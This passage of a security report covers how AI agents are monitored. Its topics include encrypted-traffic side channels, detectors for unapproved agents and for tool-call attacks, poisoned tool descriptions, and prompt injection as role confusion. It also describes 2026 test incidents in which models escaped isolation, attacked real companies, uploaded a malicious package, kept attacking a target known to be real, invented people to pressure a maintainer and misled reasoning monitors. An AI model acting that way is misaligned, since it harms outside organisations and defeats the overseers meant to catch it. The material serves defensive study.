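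McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching at least 20% of the target conversations. For one of these, OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision falls to 10.5% when the share caught rises to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of their collection, would account for that drop, so the test is too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for such an uncommon topic. They advise a conservative reading, and they tested only one topic.

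Techniques that make models faster can also leak information. In *speculative decoding*, the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps those that the model confirms, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes research that used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with more than 75% accuracy. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy for one variant fell to 24%, still far above the 2% expected from guessing.

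### Padding protects users and hinders monitors

Providers can reduce these leaks by adding random text to each part of a streamed answer, so that packet sizes no longer match token lengths. *Whisper Leak* (2025), by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, reports that OpenAI added such a field to its responses, Microsoft's Azure service copied it, and Mistral introduced a similar one. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied to McDonald and Bar Or. The paper's main results predate the fixes.

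McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked relatively badly.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

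These reductions look small, but Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on Azure. That is plausible for rare topics. Against Claude 3 Haiku, without any deliberate defence, the best attack scored 91.2%, but projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. However, an attacker who has other reasons to suspect a particular person needs much less precision.

When AI providers pad model calls, a company that monitors its agents without decrypting their traffic loses the same information as an eavesdropper. Those calls may be the company's best source of information. In ANT, eight methods recognised scenarios more accurately from model calls alone than from all traffic, by 5.6 percentage points on average. Padding by an AI provider doesn't change an agent's connections to other sites, so it should interfere less with detecting web attacks than with detecting malicious code,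 which most of the methods already did badly. Li and colleagues did not compare padded with unpadded traffic, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Encrypted traffic would still reveal some information if packet sizes and data volumes were hidden. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on them, their classifier still recognised the task of a team of agents in 54% to 59% of cases, compared with about 85% with all features and 10% by chance. Hiding the timing as well would require sending packets of uniform size at a fixed rate. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection that uses a lot of bandwidth and adds a lot of delay. A monitor would then see little except that a connection exists and its destination.

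Microsoft also advises people who worry about eavesdroppers to use a virtual private network, or VPN, which sends their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. If an employee uses a private VPN at work, the company's network monitor can no longer identify the destinations either.

Padding conflicts less with monitoring where the company controls the device or the tools, because it can keep logs there that padding doesn't affect and an outside eavesdropper can't read. Providers therefore have a good reason to pad traffic by default, even though padding weakens network monitoring. This would mostly affect companies that can observe only the network.

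Monitoring can invade privacy even if the traffic stays encrypted. A monitor that infers topics could learn that an employee has asked about an illness or a legal problem. Canale and Soulis say such analysis comes "uncomfortably close to the content that a governance tool should not look at". Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use auditing methods like theirs to infer what users do in private.

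### Finding agents that nobody approved

A company may only want to know which agents its employees run, malicious or not. Web proxies and cloud security products usually identify agents by matching traffic destinations against a catalogue. Microsoft's product lists more than 31,000 applications but can't discover any others. Such tools also can't tell an approved program from an unapproved script when both call the same provider.

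Canale and Soulis's Windows detector, described earlier, combines network and device records. It lists open connections with the program behind each one, then looks for the remote addresses in the laptop's DNS cache. It also checks connections against the address range that Anthropic reserves for its service, so it can recognise those connections after the cache entry has expired. Its main rule for agents without a product name flags a program that communicates with a model and has started a command line. It also checks settings, installed software and traces of past use.

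The table compares its majority result over the five bench runs with those of three simpler detectors.

| Detector | Agents found | Benign workloads flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | undefined |
| Interpreter with a web connection and a command line | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 69% |
| Any program with a web connection and a command line | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 71% |
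| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 100% |

Each behavioural rule raised four false alarms, on the three behavioural twins and on an ordinary software package installation. The rules also missed an agent that used a model on the laptop itself and one that controlled a browser instead of a command line.

The perfect score of Canale and Soulis's detector overstates how well it would work in a company. They corrected two of its rules after seeing results from the same bench. In two of the five runs it missed two of the agents, which the majority score doesn't show. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only nine benign workloads, so its false positive rate could still be above 25%. It also scanned within seconds of each agent's start, whereas in normal use it would scan once an hour.

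The delay matters most for providers that share addresses with other sites, because the detector then depends on the short-lived DNS cache. Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to four such providers for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. The detector could attribute the connection in 168 of 288 scans. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open.

In separate tests, the detector missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. Recording events continuously would help catch short runs, but not agents that use an unlisted relay. Windows can log which program looked up a model provider's name and whether it then started a command line, although a company would have to store and search far more data.

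Canale and Soulis designed their detector to inform employees rather than block their agents. It shows a notice about the company's policy and records that the user accepted it. It doesn't read prompts or files, but its hourly results build up into a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that European data protection law requires an impact assessment. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

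## Does reading the content of tool calls detect attacks better?

Reading the content of tool calls probably detects attacks better. In the most direct comparison so far, a detector given only tool names and reply lengths did little better than guessing, but it improved a lot when given the text. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the attacked and harmless sessions in that study differed in other ways besides the attack. The text often contains private data, which makes it risky to store.

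### What a tool gateway records

The ANT classifiers saw only encrypted packets, but a tool gateway records the tool, arguments and reply of each call, in order. If an agent reads a payroll file and then emails its contents, for example, the gateway records both calls.

| | First call | Second call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | read_file | send_email |
| Arguments | The file's name | The recipient's address; the text "Payroll for March: …" |
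| Reply | "Payroll for March: …" | "Message sent" |

A program can turn these records into a *session graph*, in which each call is a node and links join related calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses two kinds of link. A sequence link joins each call to the next one. A data-flow link joins two calls if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier call's reply, or any of the reply's first five words that is longer than four characters. Here the word "payroll" matches, so both kinds of link join the two calls.

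This rule skips replies longer than 1,000 characters, and it misses copying if the agent encodes the file before sending it. But even a perfect rule would produce the same graph for two emails that differ only in the recipient's address, one sent to the company's accountant and the other to a thief.

Ignoring that address causes many false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that checks which operations an agent performs but not their content. It flagged 41.2% of 4,160 harmless sessions, in which agents looked up things like project deadlines and emailed them to colleagues.

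### Metadata against content

Zavrak's main data set is RAS-Eval, a benchmark that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in the paper now titled *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents …*. RAS-Eval has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, from 80 tasks such as managing files and searching the web. In about 82% of the attacked sessions, the attack changed both the arguments and the replies.

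In the metadata version of the test, the detector received each tool's name, the length of the reply and a hash of the arguments (a number calculated from them that doesn't reveal their meaning). In the content version, it received *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With the same type of neural network, AUROC was 0.640 with metadata and 0.891 with embeddings.

The table shows how several detectors did with content.

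| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network (GAT) | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

The graph added little, since logistic regression, a much simpler method that ignores the links between calls, tied with the best graph network. Random forest and XGBoost did best. Both are *tree ensembles*, which combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the embeddings.

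The metadata detector was a weak baseline. It had no timing information, and it treated a hash as a quantity, which is close to using a random number. Its score also varied a lot across the three random splits of the data (standard deviation 0.106). A detector with better metadata might score above 0.64, although that metadata still couldn't include the recipient's address in the payroll example.

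XGBoost's false positive rate is too high for routine use. If one session in 1,000 were attacked, its precision would be

(0.927 × 0.001) / (0.927 × 0.001 + 0.071 × 0.999) ≈ 1.3%

so only about one alert in 78 would be real.

Small changes are also hard to detect. In one split, GraphSAGE caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and replies but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed arguments alone. Zavrak attributes this to the embedding, which barely changes when one value is replaced. This is a serious weakness, since an attacker who wants the payroll file may only need to replace the recipient. The program also cuts each text to 512 characters before calculating its embedding, so it would miss an instruction further down a long web page.

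Results were much worse on ATBench, a more varied data set with 502 harmless sessions, 497 attacked ones and 2,084 tools. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that caught 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of harmless sessions. Most ATBench sessions are short, and Zavrak describes the attacks in them as subtler. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.986 on a mixture of both data sets and 832 extra harmless sessions. However, the extra sessions came from a source with no attacks, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the source.

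### Why familiar tasks raise the score

Zavrak's main results come from tests on tasks that were not in the training data. When he divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both the training and test sets, AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content.

A detector can often identify a task from its tools. RAS-Eval averages about 47 attacked sessions and 8 harmless ones per task, and the ratio presumably varies between tasks. A detector trained on a task can learn how often that task's sessions were attacked and use that rate to classify new ones. This doesn't help with tasks that weren't in its training data, so the lower scores are a better guide to real use.

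Even when the training and test data use separate tasks, the same planted text can appear in both, because Fu and Wang's team built the attacks from 58 fixed templates for 29 tools. Zavrak doesn't discuss this. The attacks also succeeded only 73% of the time on average in the original tests, so the attack probably failed in many of the "attacked" sessions. A company might want alerts about those too, but detecting a failed attack is different from detecting a leak.

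### Could the detector be recognising the model?

All the attacked sessions come from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones come from eight models. A detector could therefore do well by learning how GLM-4-Flash writes tool-call arguments.

A detector that recognised GLM-4-Flash perfectly and knew nothing about attacks would have

AUROC = 1 − s/2

where s is GLM-4-Flash's share of the harmless sessions. It would rank every attacked session above the other models' harmless sessions and tie with GLM-4-Flash's own. Eight models and 80 tasks give 640 combinations, of which 605 produced a usable session. If each combination ran once, s is between 7% and 13%, and this detector's AUROC would be between 0.93 and 0.96. That is higher than any of the graph networks and only slightly below XGBoost.

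Zavrak tested whether metadata could identify GLM-4-Flash among the harmless sessions, and it could not (AUROC 0.41). But the successful detectors used the text, where a model's style would show. Some of their improvement over metadata could therefore come from recognising the model, and he acknowledges that his test doesn't rule this out.

Recognising GLM-4-Flash is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the detector's results. The attacks that changed only arguments also ran on that model, and GraphSAGE missed most of them. A detector that recognised the model would have caught them. Zavrak says there are too few harmless GLM-4-Flash sessions for a full test on that model alone, but he could still compare how often the detector wrongly flags those sessions with how often it wrongly flags sessions from the other seven models. Running the attacks on several models would be a better test.

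### Auditing and blocking

Zavrak's detector needs the whole session, so it can raise an alert only after the payroll email has been sent. It is useful for audits and investigations but can't prevent the leak. To block an attack, a gateway has to hold each call until a check is complete, and that check can't use information from later calls.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measures how early a simple set of rules could raise an alarm. In recordings of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and only at that call in another 17.7%. They missed the remaining 29.9%. A gateway that checked every call before passing it on could in principle have stopped the roughly 70% of attacks that the rules caught.

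However, the rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because they effectively checked only the type of action, and ordinary tasks also send email and move money. In banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The paper recommends using the rules to select cases for human review, not to block calls.

A language model can instead review each action as it happens. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that reviewing every action caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Reviewing only actions that matched certain rules used 69% fewer tokens and flagged 5.9% of safe runs, but caught only 72.8% of unsafe ones. Some unsafe runs were missed because the important action, such as a click in a browser, didn't match the rules.

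Even a complete record of tool calls doesn't show what a tool's code does once it is called. In a later version of RAS-Eval with 800 attack tasks, Fu and colleagues' checker counted 93.8% of attacks as successful when it could inspect files and other changes on the machine. With only the tool-call records, it counted 47.0% as successful and missed every attack hidden in a tool's own code.

### What other detectors need

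*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) needs gateway logs and a history of normal runs. It works out which tools normally follow which others, then uses a language model to summarise the conditions for each step. In a clinic agent, for example, a report of knee pain should lead to orthopaedics. It flags a run if the tools are called in an unfamiliar order or the conditions don't hold.

Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, the detector caught 96.3% of abnormal runs in a simulated clinic and 93.3% in simulated corporate purchasing. The published scores imply false positive rates of about 3% and 7%. In a test at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the sequence of calls.

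Structure mattered far more here than in Zavrak's study. With another language model, TraceAegis's F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.499 when its model of the normal order of steps was removed. The results probably differ because the agents and attacks did. Liu and colleagues studied agents with fixed workflows, which have a stable order to learn, unlike an agent that does something different each day. Some of their attacks also changed the order of steps, whereas most attacks in RAS-Eval change the text.

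Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, look inside the model instead. Their system detects poisoned tool descriptions, in which a malicious server hides instructions in the text that tells the agent what a tool does. It uses the model's *attention weights*, which control how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. For every tool the agent did not call, it calculates

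ratio = influence of that tool's description / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description)

A high ratio suggests that an unrelated description influenced the call. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, a strict threshold caught 91.2% of poisoned calls and flagged 0.9% of normal calls made while a poisoned description was present. It flagged none of the 479 calls made when none was present.

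Companies that use a commercial model through its provider normally can't read its attention weights, so only the provider could run MindGuard there. Wang and colleagues go too far when they argue that monitoring behaviour is fundamentally ineffective against this attack because the poisoned tool never has to run. The gateway still records the resulting call, such as an email to a stranger, and it also has the poisoned description if it relays the list of tools.

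A detector can have access to traces, the records of agents' actions, and still not be useful. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify traces. The model answered 74% of security questions correctly but did badly on actual traces, labelling 9 of 15 attacks and 10 of 15 harmless traces as malicious and all the others as suspicious. One false alarm was for a routine task in which an agent queried a database, made a report and emailed it.

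Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless had no effect. Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was 90% about attacks. By the paper's own count, about 18% of the data was general helpfulness examples, so his estimate is too high, but harmless workflows may still have been too rare.

The results below come from different data and kinds of attack, so they don't rank the detectors.

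| Detector | What it needs | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zavrak, XGBoost | Arguments, replies and labelled attacks | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, clinic | Gateway logs and a history of normal runs | 96.3% | about 3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | The model's attention weights | 91.2% | 0.9% |
| Del Rosario | Traces of actions | 60.0% | 66.7% |

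### Formats for recording agent events

A detector that must work with many agent programs needs their records in a common format. Security teams already use general event formats such as CEF, LEEF and OCSF, and OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for tracing what software does. Del Rosario's detector reads OpenTelemetry traces that list the time, agent, action and status of each step.

*Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) proposes adding agent-specific fields to the general security formats. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not an adopted standard. This version was due to expire on 25 June 2026. The draft has five categories of event: discovering an agent, assessing its risk, accessing data, enforcing a policy, and tracking how data changes and moves. Shared fields identify the user, the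 agent, the session and any earlier event that led to this one, so an investigator could reconstruct most of a session graph.

To protect privacy, the draft recommends capturing metadata without recording the content of conversations. Its sample record of a file upload includes the tool's name, the number of bytes, the destination and a label for the type of data, but not the file. Such a record would help a company find leaks to unexpected sites, but it would not provide the text that Zavrak's best detectors need. The draft isn't entirely consistent here, because it also lists a tool's "parameters" among the things to capture, and in the payroll example those include the whole email.

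Iqbal reports more than 95% accuracy in finding unapproved AI programs from network metadata, but this figure does not measure attack detection. The evidence is 28 minutes of traffic from one company, in which the method identified all 57 transactions of a single code editor.

### What it costs to store the text

A full log of the payroll session contains a second copy of the payroll file. People who aren't allowed to open the original might be able to read the log. The log is also as attractive to attackers as a decrypting proxy. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes finding email addresses and other personal data in the prompts and answers of agents at Datadog, a monitoring software company.

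They recommend masking credentials before they appear in an agent's answer, while still letting the agent pass them to authorised tools. Masking has to be selective, because removing every email address from the log would also remove the only detail that distinguishes the accountant from the thief. A company could replace each address with a consistent code and record whether the address belongs to an outsider. It could also run the detector inside the gateway and keep the text only for sessions that trigger an alert, but then it would have little evidence if it later learned of an attack the detector had missed.

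Full records don't always prove a leak either. Levine and colleagues look for sessions that contain both a suspicious prompt and sensitive data in a tool's reply, and they treat a match as a reason to investigate. To confirm a leak, they need evidence that the data appeared in an answer or went to an unauthorised destination. They also found agents that contacted model providers without going through the company's gateway, so a gateway's log can miss some agents entirely even if it records every call the gateway relays.

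Stored text can also mislead the models that review it. Fu and colleagues found that language models used as judges often changed their verdicts after small edits to a record, such as an added claim that the agent had worked securely. A reviewing model without tools can't send the payroll file anywhere, but a planted instruction could still make it mark the session as safe.

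## How is an AI system that attacks others, or relays an attacker's commands, noticed?

People usually notice late that an AI system is attacking others or relaying an attacker's commands, and mostly from records on a device or at the AI provider. In the 2026 test incidents with published dates, the delay ranged from about three days to seven months. Network traffic first alerted people in only one of them, but it could have done so in several others, because the attacks came from machines that were supposed to have no internet access.

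### Malware that hides behind an AI service

Malware on a company's machine normally has to contact its operator for instructions. Security teams call this *command and control*, and they look for it by checking outgoing connections for suspicious destinations. An attacker can evade this check by leaving the instructions on a service the company already trusts.

Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that fetched an attacker's commands through an interface OpenAI offers to programmers, then ran them on the victim's machine. Microsoft describes the role of OpenAI's service as storage or a relay, so no language model had to write or read the commands.

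On the network, this looks like a company machine opening an encrypted connection to OpenAI. The server's certificate is genuine, and an allowlist would permit the connection at any company whose staff use OpenAI's products. CyberInsider's *Microsoft uncovers new backdoor using OpenAI API for stealthy comms* describes the traffic as blending in with ordinary use of AI services. A proxy that decrypts the connection could read the messages, but it would still have to recognise them as commands, and an attacker can separately encrypt the messages before sending them.

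Microsoft's incident response team found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while investigating a break-in. By then the attackers had been inside for several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*. The first evidence seems to have come from the machines themselves. Investigators found web shells, which let an intruder run commands through a web server, and traced them to malicious processes. The attackers had also altered Microsoft Visual Studio utilities, which are programming tools, to load malicious code.

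Canale and Soulis's detector flags a program that contacts a model provider and has started a command line, so it might have flagged this malware too. But it would have reported the malware as an unapproved AI agent, and programming tools that contact OpenAI are common on developers' laptops. The provider could look for accounts that keep storing and retrieving text but rarely ask a model for an answer, and it wouldn't need to read the text. An attacker could defeat that check by adding some ordinary questions.

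Some newer malware uses an AI model to generate commands. Google described one example, PROMPTSPY, in May 2026. In a statement quoted by UPI, the company said that with such malware, models "interpret system states to dynamically generate commands". The malware has to describe the victim's machine in a form the model can read, so a provider that hosts the model receives much clearer evidence than it would if the malware used its service only to relay an attacker's commands. The victim's network logs would look much the same in both cases.

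### People who attack with agents

When a person uses an AI agent to break into a company, the company sees port scans, login attempts and stolen passwords. Little of this shows whether a person or an agent is carrying out the attack. The AI provider is better placed to tell, because it can read the attacker's instructions and the agent's replies.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of its models, identified and disrupted the campaign. The company attributed it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who had tried to infiltrate about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Anthropic published no network recordings,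 code samples or attacker addresses, so other companies couldn't search their own logs for the same group, and outsiders can't verify much of the account.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines what Google sees in Gemini with its own research and with investigations at companies that attackers had broken into. Those investigations can uncover attacks that did not involve Gemini.

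Google's next report includes the earliest detection of any case here. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected China-linked group used Gemini to design a framework that would automatically scan for open ports and carry out the first steps of a break-in. The group never finished building it, and Google shut down the assets involved. A provider can stop an attack this early only if the attackers use its model, because no provider has a record of what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

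Google also said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. This is useful evidence about the attackers Google can see, but weaker evidence about attackers who run their own models, because their victims may not be able to tell that an agent was involved.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

In 2026, AI models also attacked real organisations without anyone intending it. To test how well a new model can hack, developers give it a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which it must break into a simulated company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They often switch off the safeguards that block hacking in the public product, so they can measure what the model can do. In the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, isolation from the internet was supposed to make this safe.

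That isolation failed in tests run with Irregular, an outside company that builds such exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text.

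Google's Gemini broke into three companies in similar tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, and it stopped once it identified the companies as real. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular called this the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

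The table adds two cases with different causes. In one, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, and in the other, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access on purpose.

| Case | When the attacks happened | When the tester or developer learned | What exposed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | Review of old transcripts |
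| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Second review of transcripts |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | Notice from Irregular |
| Meta, one incident | Not published | Late July | Notice from Irregular |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | Alert about unusual use of credentials |
| AISI, ten test runs | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Alert about outgoing traffic |

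Anthropic started its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. It searched 141,006 test runs, found the three incidents within a day, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it notified the other developers in late July, so the Google and Meta cases may have been noticed only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Google confirmed its incidents in September, after press reports. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had judged public disclosure unnecessary.

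Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations in July, and they hadn't detected the activity either. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage, but Anthropic didn't learn of the attack until its own review.

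### What traffic monitoring could have caught

These tests should have been unusually easy to monitor. A network with no internet access should have no connections to public addresses, so an alarm on any such connection would have almost no false positives. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets, which even basic flow records would have shown.

Anthropic accepts that it or Irregular could have found the problem sooner by testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the test logs in real time, or reviewing network logs more thoroughly. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode is mainly about managing a supplier, since the cases at four companies all came from one misconfigured environment. That reasonably explains why the models could get online, but not what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised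 that its target was a real company and kept attacking it.

Transcript reviews can also miss incidents. Anthropic reports that its first search, in which an AI agent looked for suspicious runs, missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, and this led them to the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

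A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the three main incidents. They missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. Anthropic says that monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, but it built and tested them after it knew what to look for.

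Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call from the PyPI run, one at a time and out of context. The copies labelled 79% of these outputs as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. A separate reviewer that sees the tool results without the agent's reasoning might therefore recognize real systems more often, but the 79% figure doesn't show how often it would mistake a simulated system for a real one.

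OpenAI's case was harder to catch because its agents, whose sandboxes had no direct internet access, went through a server that did. This server, Artifactory, is an internal one that downloads software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, first on 26 May. The weakness resembles the one in EchoLeak, where a permitted Microsoft service fetched the attacker's address. A strict allowlist on Artifactory's own connections would probably have blocked much of the agents' traffic.

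An internal team at OpenAI noticed part of the problem in late May, when it saw agents leaving each other messages on the server and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a later outage didn't know how significant this was. They had the server rebuilt in early July, and agents were back online by 8 July. In the following days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access, an alert about unusual activity with the server's credentials finally started the investigation.

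The AISI incident is the one case that was first noticed through outgoing traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing agent activity within minutes and had stopped all the runs within an hour. It found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer had refused the code.

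That alert required no decryption, but it depended on the agent using Tor, which it did to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Visits to GitHub over an ordinary connection would have looked normal, since the agents were allowed to go online and download tools. The activity had begun three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it found the activity through general security monitoring, and says it is now building a way to monitor each test as it runs.

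### How a website can tell which agent is calling

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's admission came ten days after the 11 July attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Websites have only weak ways to identify an agent. Any program can copy the name in another program's User-Agent string. An operator can publish its network addresses, but these change, and several customers of a cloud company may share one. *Web Bot Auth* is a proposed standard that uses cryptographic signatures instead, based on an existing method for signing web requests.

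1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. Before each request, the operator's software lists what it will sign. The list includes the name of the website, the times when the signature was created and expires, and an identifier for the key.
3. The software signs the list with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, usually with the address of the operator's domain.
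4. The website obtains the public key and checks that the signature matches, names this website and hasn't expired.
5. The website decides whether to admit, limit or refuse the agent.

Because the signature covers the website's name, a dishonest site can't reuse it to impersonate the agent elsewhere. Someone who copied a signed request could still send it to the same site again until the signature expired. The operator can prevent this by adding a random value to each signature, if the site rejects values it has already seen.

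Large companies were the first to adopt the scheme. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, helped develop it and checks the signatures for its customers. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Amazon added support to its cloud services later that year. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't mean a visitor is malicious, or even an agent.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the request. An attacker can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If an attacker uses a planted instruction to take control of an honest operator's agent, the operator's software will sign the resulting harmful requests as usual. The signature also may not cover the content of a request, such as the text in a form.

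Signatures are still useful for accountability. A site that receives harmful signed requests knows which operator to contact and can block that operator's key without blocking everyone else on the same cloud service. A site can also give known operators more access, as long as it keeps checking what their agents do.

Web Bot Auth would probably not have helped Hugging Face identify its intruders, because it relies on the operator's software to sign requests. OpenAI's agents were sending theirs through a package server, which would not normally sign them. An operator could instead sign all traffic as it leaves its network, but this would require a proxy that can decrypt and alter each request, and such a proxy could also have blocked the agents' requests.

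## Why is the origin of content a security concern?

The origin of content matters because AI systems give some sources more authority than others but can't reliably tell from a text alone who wrote it. An agent that mistakes a stranger's instruction for its user's will carry it out with the user's permissions. Developers face a similar problem when they collect training data, as do companies when they install tools. Traffic monitoring catches little of the harmful content because much of it comes from hosts with good reputations.

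### What a model can know about the author

Developers label the parts of the context window with roles, such as "user" or "tool output", and train models to rank them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role the model has assigned to a passage. They trained the probes on passages that differed only in their labels, so the probes could learn only the labels' effect. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output. In one model, the probes put the chance that it was user text at 88% and tool output at 9%.

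Style therefore mattered more than the label, and attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded in the runs with the least role confusion and 70% in those with the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so this evidence can't show how well the newest commercial models keep roles apart.

Better training can't solve the problem completely, for a reason that Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, set out mathematically. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a trusted tool or from somebody else. Let Q₁ and Q₀ be the probability distributions of the texts that the two would produce. A reader who sees only the text and guesses as well as possible is wrong with probability

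error = ½ × (1 − TV(Q₁, Q₀))

The total variation distance (TV) is 1 if the two sources never produce the same text and 0 if their texts follow the same distribution. An attacker who can write anything the tool could write can bring TV down to 0, and the reader can then tell the sources apart no better than by tossing a coin. To do better, the reader needs something the attacker can't produce, such as a code that depends on a secret key.

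Judging content on its merits is a poor substitute for knowing its origin. Kawada and Kellis gave models wrong answers to logic puzzles. Models that rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still used the same answer in 93% to 100% of cases when they received it while solving the puzzle.

### Missing, forged and taken-over origin

Some content carries no record of its origin. For example, when a crawler saves a news page as plain text, the file may not show where the journalist's article ends and the readers' comments begin.

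An attacker can also fake where an instruction comes from. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar.

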